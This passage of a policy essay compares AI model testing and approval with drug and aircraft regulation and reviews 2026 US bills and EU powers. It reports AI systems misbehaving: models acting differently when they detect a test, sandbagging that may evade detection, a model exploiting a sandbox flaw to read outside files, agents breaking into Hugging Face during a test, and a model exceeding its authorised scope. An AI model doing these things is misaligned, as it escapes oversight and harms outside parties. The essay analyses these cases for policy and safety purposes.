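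Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, also wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to recognise that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen, Krywko reports. A car maker can drive a prototype on a public road before selling it. An AI developer can let its own staff use a new model, but Transluce found that models tend to answer more cautiously when they take the user for an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that internal use doesn't quite show how a model will behave with the public.

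Volkswagen's case also differs from that of AI developers because people at the company created the software deliberately. Investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. As far as anyone knows, AI developers have not instructed their models to behave well only in tests. In the study by Apollo and OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested increased even after the researchers had removed examples of such awareness from the training material. Punishing deliberate cheating would therefore do little to prevent models from recognising tests.

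The developer is still responsible for what it does after finding such behaviour. If its records show that a model behaves much worse in real use than in tests, and it publishes only the test scores, it is doing something close to what Volkswagen did. It should also be careful about training a model to stop mentioning tests. Hobbhahn worries that attempts to fix the problem may only make a model's awareness of being tested harder to detect.

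### When testers fail to find an ability

Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their methods would reveal it 60% of the time if it were there. After they fail to find it, the chance that the model has it is still

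(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

If their methods would reveal it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%, but nobody knows the true detection rate. Repeating the test many times doesn't help if every attempt has the same defect, such as a missing tool.

A model might also underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo found evidence of this in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer reports that OpenAI found Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to, and wrote that if the model tried covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This does not show that Astra sandbags without instructions, but it does mean that OpenAI's failure to catch it sandbagging is weak evidence that it never happens.

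A failed attempt to get a model to do a dangerous task is more informative if the test plan sets a minimum amount of effort. Developers should also check their methods on a task they already know the model can do. If the methods fail there, a failure on the dangerous task is very weak evidence that the model can't do it.

#### Errors in the tests

A faulty test can also hide an ability, making a model look safer than it is. In 2024 OpenAI asked experienced programmers to examine a sample of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems. The programmers flagged about 61% of the sampled problems because the automatic checks might reject a correct solution.

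Developers also make mistakes when they run tests. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing its system card because it had configured the test wrongly.

Sometimes the developer doubts a result that counts against its model. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people instead of real ones and seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between capable models. Those are sound reasons to want a better test, but until there is one, the developer should apply the safeguards that the threshold calls for. Otherwise it could dismiss high scores while accepting low ones as evidence of safety.

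### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation has its own difficulty certifying neural networks, the kind of software that AI models are built on. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional certification methods have worked for some less critical uses, such as reading runway signs, but are not sufficient for the most critical ones. EASA and the FAA have issued only initial guidance. EASA wants evidence that a network behaves reliably in all its intended operating conditions, but a finite set of tests can't prove this when there are too many possible inputs to check.

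Christensen and colleagues study a system that gives pilots advice on avoiding collisions. Its original table of advice takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

Christensen and colleagues' solution is to run the network on every entry in the table before flight and store the correct advice for each entry it gets wrong. In use, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no correction. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the corrections supplied the rest. The researchers used simplified versions of the collision system, and their check covers the points in the table but not every value between them.

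This method needs a complete list of situations and a correct answer for each, and neither exists for a chatbot. If its vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts that are 1,000 fragments long, far too many for testing to cover a meaningful share.

AI developers can still borrow the idea of surrounding a network with something simpler that engineers can check. For example, they could limit which computers a model can reach or require a person to approve every payment. These limits don't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use, but they do have to withstand the model's attempts to get around them. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in the barrier around it and read files on the other side.

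## Deciding who can stop a test or refuse a release

Some tests are dangerous in themselves, so someone has to decide whether they should go ahead, and someone has to be able to act on the results. Regulators of aircraft and drugs can refuse permission for a dangerous test, and they can refuse to let the finished product go on sale. No US law gives an agency either power over AI models in general.

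### Permission to begin a dangerous test

The FDA's first chance to refuse a new drug comes before any volunteer takes it. Within 30 days of the company's application, the agency can place the trial on "clinical hold", which bars the company from starting until it has resolved the agency's objections. The FDA can also halt a trial that has already begun. Federal regulations allow a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the danger. The FDA can also hold a Phase II or III trial whose design is clearly inadequate to meet its objectives, since patients would be taking a risk for nothing.

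A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a trial is safe. In March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received a new antibody, TGN1412, in a trial the British regulator had approved. The dose was about one five-hundredth of the amount that had appeared safe in animals. Within hours the men were critically ill, though all six survived. The doctors had given them the drug a few minutes apart, too quickly to see how the first man reacted. Experts who reviewed the case recommended giving such drugs to one volunteer first and waiting before giving them to others.

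An aircraft company needs an experimental certificate before it can fly a prototype. It must tell the FAA the purpose, approximate number and location of the flights. It must test over open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic, and it can't carry paying passengers. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 crashed during a takeoff test in New Mexico, killing all four members of the test crew. Investigators found that Gulfstream had set the takeoff speeds too low and had not properly examined earlier warning signs. The certificate did not prevent the mistake, but no one else was on board.

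### An AI test that harmed an outside company

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test that used an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack.

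A regulator with power only over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not asked to release anything. The closest equivalent in drug regulation would be a trial that injured people who had never volunteered.

The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills that followed, has the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As introduced, it apparently would not have applied to the breach.

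The exclusion exists because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a developer that had to report every instance might test less. A better rule would exclude only incidents whose effects stayed inside the test environment.

#### What a permit for AI tests might require

Most AI tests can't hurt anyone, so a regulator should ignore them. A permit makes sense for tests that could affect outsiders, such as tests where agents try to hack computers. Developers run tests too often to wait 30 days for each one, so the permit would have to cover a type of test for several months, much as an experimental certificate covers a series of flights. The developer would describe the barriers around the model, who watches the test, and what would make them stop it.

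The lesson of TGN1412 also applies, since a developer can start with a few agents and wait before running more. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of getting out during a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets out is about 70% with 1,200 agents (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) and about 1% with ten, so a trial run with ten would probably reveal nothing wrong. Starting small limits the harm from a common fault, but the developer would still need good monitoring to catch a rare one. Agents that can exchange messages, as those in the July test did, also create dangers that don't exist when each works alone.

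#### Permission before training

*Certified Safe* would require permission even earlier. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need a "training authorization" before it started training the model. The developer would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would progress, and show that it had put agreed safety and security measures in place. The regulator would then monitor the training.

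The main argument for requiring permission this early is that someone may steal the model before its release, and the model file contains almost everything the developer paid for. Early permission would also help with models that a company uses internally but never sells.

A regulator would find this decision harder than the FDA's. The FDA has animal data on a drug that already exists, but nobody can test a model before training it, and *Certified Safe* itself warns that new abilities can appear unpredictably. The regulator could judge the security measures fairly well but would mostly be guessing about the model's abilities. It would therefore make sense to grant permission in stages and decide again when a checkpoint's abilities exceed the developer's estimate.

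OpenAI has proposed safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead under stated conditions. This suits AI better than a fixed checklist because the developer has to explain why its particular precautions are enough. But a company can write a persuasive case for almost anything it wants to do, so the proposal would be most useful if someone outside the company could reject the case.

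### How the power to refuse changes what companies reveal

The power to refuse approval keeps bad products off the market and also gives companies a reason to study their products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The need for approval also makes companies hand over disappointing trials, which is why the FDA's files on antidepressants were much more complete than the medical journals.

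*Certified Safe* makes a similar argument about AI developers, which currently know far more about their models than anyone else and have little reason to share that knowledge. If they needed approval, they would have to earn the regulator's trust and would benefit from developing tests that could show a model was safe. In return, the regulator would have to protect their trade secrets, as the FAA does with aircraft designs.

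The power to refuse a release also gives a company that fears refusal a reason not to look for dangers the regulator hasn't asked about. This power therefore works best when the regulator can demand particular tests and see every test the company has already run.

#### Why a fine is a weaker threat

The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies treat fines as an ordinary cost, whereas a drug company can't get around a refusal by paying. The pending AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would cover systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed the daily revenue of the smallest systems. But the owner of a system that earned $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the $20 million fine and keep most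 of the revenue.

Few companies would openly defy a shutdown order, because their customers and lawyers would object. A company is more likely to delay or argue while it continues to earn money.

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has the most leverage just before a drug goes on sale and considerably less afterwards. The long dispute over withdrawing Makena is a good example of this drop in leverage.

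### What can go wrong with the regulator

An agency with no product to sell can still have conflicts of interest, because it often depends on the industry it regulates for money and advice.

#### Money from the industry

Fees from drug companies let the FDA hire enough reviewers, but the AI Now Institute objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies, which gives them leverage. Reviewers who hope to work for a drug company later also have some reason to avoid displeasing it, and the institute describes the movement of staff between the FDA and the industry as a persistent problem.

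A regulator that charges no fees can also become dependent on the companies it oversees, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's employees. An AI regulator would probably do better with a levy that Congress sets by law and developers pay whether or not the regulator approves their systems. Developers should have no say in how the regulator spends the money.

#### Advisers with interests

The FDA consults more than 30 committees of outside experts, whose members may own shares in drug companies or have worked for them. Before each meeting, the agency decides whether a member's interests are a problem. If they are, it can exclude the member or, if it needs their expertise, let them take part.

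GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings held between June 2018 and May 2025 by the committees that discuss opioids. The FDA invited about 29 members to each, or roughly 490 invitations. Members had to stay out of a meeting 15 times. The FDA granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven times let someone take part despite a relationship that might make them appear biased. GAO found similar results in other FDA committees.

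These numbers are low, which could mean that the FDA chooses its advisers well or that it defines a conflict narrowly. Outsiders can't tell, because the agency has not explained how it decides. Its legally required guidance on financial conflicts was more than 13 years late when GAO reported. The agency publishes financial waivers, but ethics rules generally prevent it from publishing decisions about apparent bias. The health department accepted GAO's recommendations to make the process public.

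The committees only give advice, which limits the damage one biased member can do. But conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid in AI, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the few companies that build them, and some hold valuable shares. Excluding them all could leave a committee without the knowledge it needs. A regulator could let some of them answer questions without voting, and publish each exception with the reason for it.

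#### The cost of a slow yes

A regulator that approves a dangerous drug will face angry patients and congressional hearings. If it delays a good drug, people may die without anyone knowing the drug would have saved them, so the agency has a reason to be too cautious.

Suppose a drug would save 1,200 lives a year. Each extra month of review would then mean 100 deaths that the drug could have prevented, so it is justified only if it has at least a 2% chance of exposing a fault that would kill 5,000 people. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, but a regulator that never estimates them will tend to count only the deaths it might be blamed for.

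In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He attributes this partly to the assumption that most candidates fail, and expects AI to produce more promising drugs than the system can handle. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests and trials. That seems sensible as long as the simulations first prove accurate on drugs whose effects are already known.

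### When a company refuses its own product

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI found a serious fault in testing and gave up a product launch because of it, despite fierce competition in its market. This is evidence that self-restraint can work. A regulator might well have taken longer to reach the same decision, since it would first have had to learn what OpenAI's staff already knew.

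But the decision was entirely up to OpenAI's leaders. No agency reviewed the tests or set the conditions for a later release. Another company's leaders might judge the same results differently, particularly if they had fallen behind competitors. Outsiders also can't know how often a company sees similar results and releases the model anyway, because a release that should have been cancelled looks much like any other until something goes wrong.

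Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. The model in the Hugging Face test was unreleased too.

### The argument over approving AI models

Amodei names the FAA as a model for regulating AI. He wants outside experts to test every model above a computing-power threshold, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. This authority would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

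Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws, because it thought the dangers were too uncertain to write good rules about. Amodei argues that recent models have removed this doubt, at least for cybersecurity. The rules would burden his own company, but strict rules can also protect large companies from small rivals that can't afford to comply. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA a clear example of regulation that hinders competition.

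#### Which product the regulator should approve

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that general-purpose models go through an approval process before they reach the market. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications, such as software that screens job applicants, because a regulator can check whether they work and whom they harm. But it doubts that anyone can list the underlying model's possible harms in advance, and suggests that financial regulation may offer better lessons for models. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency.

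Amodei's short list of dangers partly answers this objection. It would miss harms such as discrimination in hiring, but these are easier to judge in the application. It seems reasonable to review the model for a few catastrophic dangers and leave most other harms to each industry's regulators.

AI Now also wants companies to show that their products are useful, so that a regulator can weigh benefit against risk as the FDA does. A regulator with evidence only of danger could set a maximum level of risk, but it couldn't judge whether a particular risk was worth taking.

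#### Critics who think approval would do harm

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticizes a Senate bill that would require federal testing before release. It argues that compliance would take time and money that developers could otherwise use to keep America ahead of its rivals. It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

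Delay can also make people less safe. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps hospitals and banks repair their systems before they are attacked. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting such organisations use the model while the review continues.

Approval would also create security problems. The same Senate bill would let the energy secretary demand a model's code, training data and weights. If the department kept its own copy of every advanced model, foreign spies would have one more place to steal them from. Reviewers could avoid that risk by working on the developer's computers.

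These are good arguments for a fast and narrow process, but they are less convincing against any power to refuse a release, because they leave open who should stop a dangerous model if its developer won't.

#### Whether approval would be constitutional

The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to stop speech before anyone has heard it. Some critics think blocking a model's release would do that, because a model is software and produces text. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

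Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that courts would probably allow an approval system. They think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. Even where it applies, the government can require a licence if it meets four conditions:

- It sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- It decides promptly.
- The company can challenge the decision in court.
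- The government has to justify a refusal.

A court would be stricter if it decided the tests targeted the content of speech, for example by checking whether a model explained how to make a biological weapon. The government would then have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, because the Supreme Court has upheld limits on speech that might help terrorists. They also think agencies would need a new law from Congress.

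The paper is a prediction about unsettled law, by writers who favour restricting dangerous models. Still, it suggests that a badly designed approval system would be at much greater legal risk than the basic requirement to get approval. Its last condition also conflicts with the main strength of drug regulation, which puts the burden of proof on the company. If a court made the government prove that a model was dangerous, missing evidence would help the developer. A law might avoid some of this conflict by making test results a condition of release, so that the government could refuse a release simply because the developer had not done the tests.

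### US law at the end of 2026

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as covered. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

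Ten days later, Anthropic had to halt access to two of its models anyway. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the cause was US export controls, which the government lifted on June 30, and access returned on July 1. So the government can sometimes stop a model without approval power by using a law written for another purpose. But export law is a poor substitute for a safety review because it was not designed to set safety tests that a developer can prepare for.

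#### Bills that would let the government say no

The table lists the main bills and drafts that would give the government more power. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department, before release | The developer has not complied with mandatory testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security Department | A covered incident |
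| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce secretary, even during development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | The model is unsafe; details under discussion in September |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
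| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA review, before release | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations |

Reason criticised the Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that released such a model without complying would pay $1 million a day.

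The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in one respect, because it could apply to a model still in development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would also let an official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The Act might have given the government a way to act on a test like the one that reached Hugging Face, but only if someone had recognised an imminent catastrophe. A requirement for permission before the test would apply whether or not anyone had recognised one.

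A draft bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the federal government block AI models and would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophes, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text when the article appeared.

Anthropic's draft is much weaker than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could then ask a judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. After the events of June, it is easy to see why Anthropic would want to keep other agencies from suspending models, and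 requiring a judge would protect against arbitrary decisions. But the draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a model was about to cause a disaster, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe. "Imminent" is a particularly hard standard to meet when a model could help make a weapon but has no user yet who wants to make one.

#### A deadline from 1938

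The American AI Security Act comes closest to drug approval. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days to examine whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

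Congress chose the same default for new drugs in 1938 and abandoned it in 1962. A deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, and courts would probably want one. But an overworked agency could approve models by accident. If the NSA had enough staff to review ten models in a period and received twelve, two could be released without a complete review. It would be safer to let the agency ask a court for more time when it can name a specific danger it has not finished testing for.

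#### Whether any of the bills will pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every member voted and no Democrat defected.

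Some Republicans support AI regulation, and several of the bills have sponsors from both parties. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), says the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain.

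As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. According to a summary that one of its sponsors issued in November, however, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one.

### What states and the European Union can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. A developer can be penalized for misleading the public about a model's dangers, but neither law requires it to get the state's approval before releasing the model.

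The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

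AI developers don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act also generally exempts testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, unless the test happens in real-world conditions. European officials can therefore order a dangerous model off the market, but they have no equivalent of the 30-day period in which the FDA can stop a dangerous drug trial from starting.
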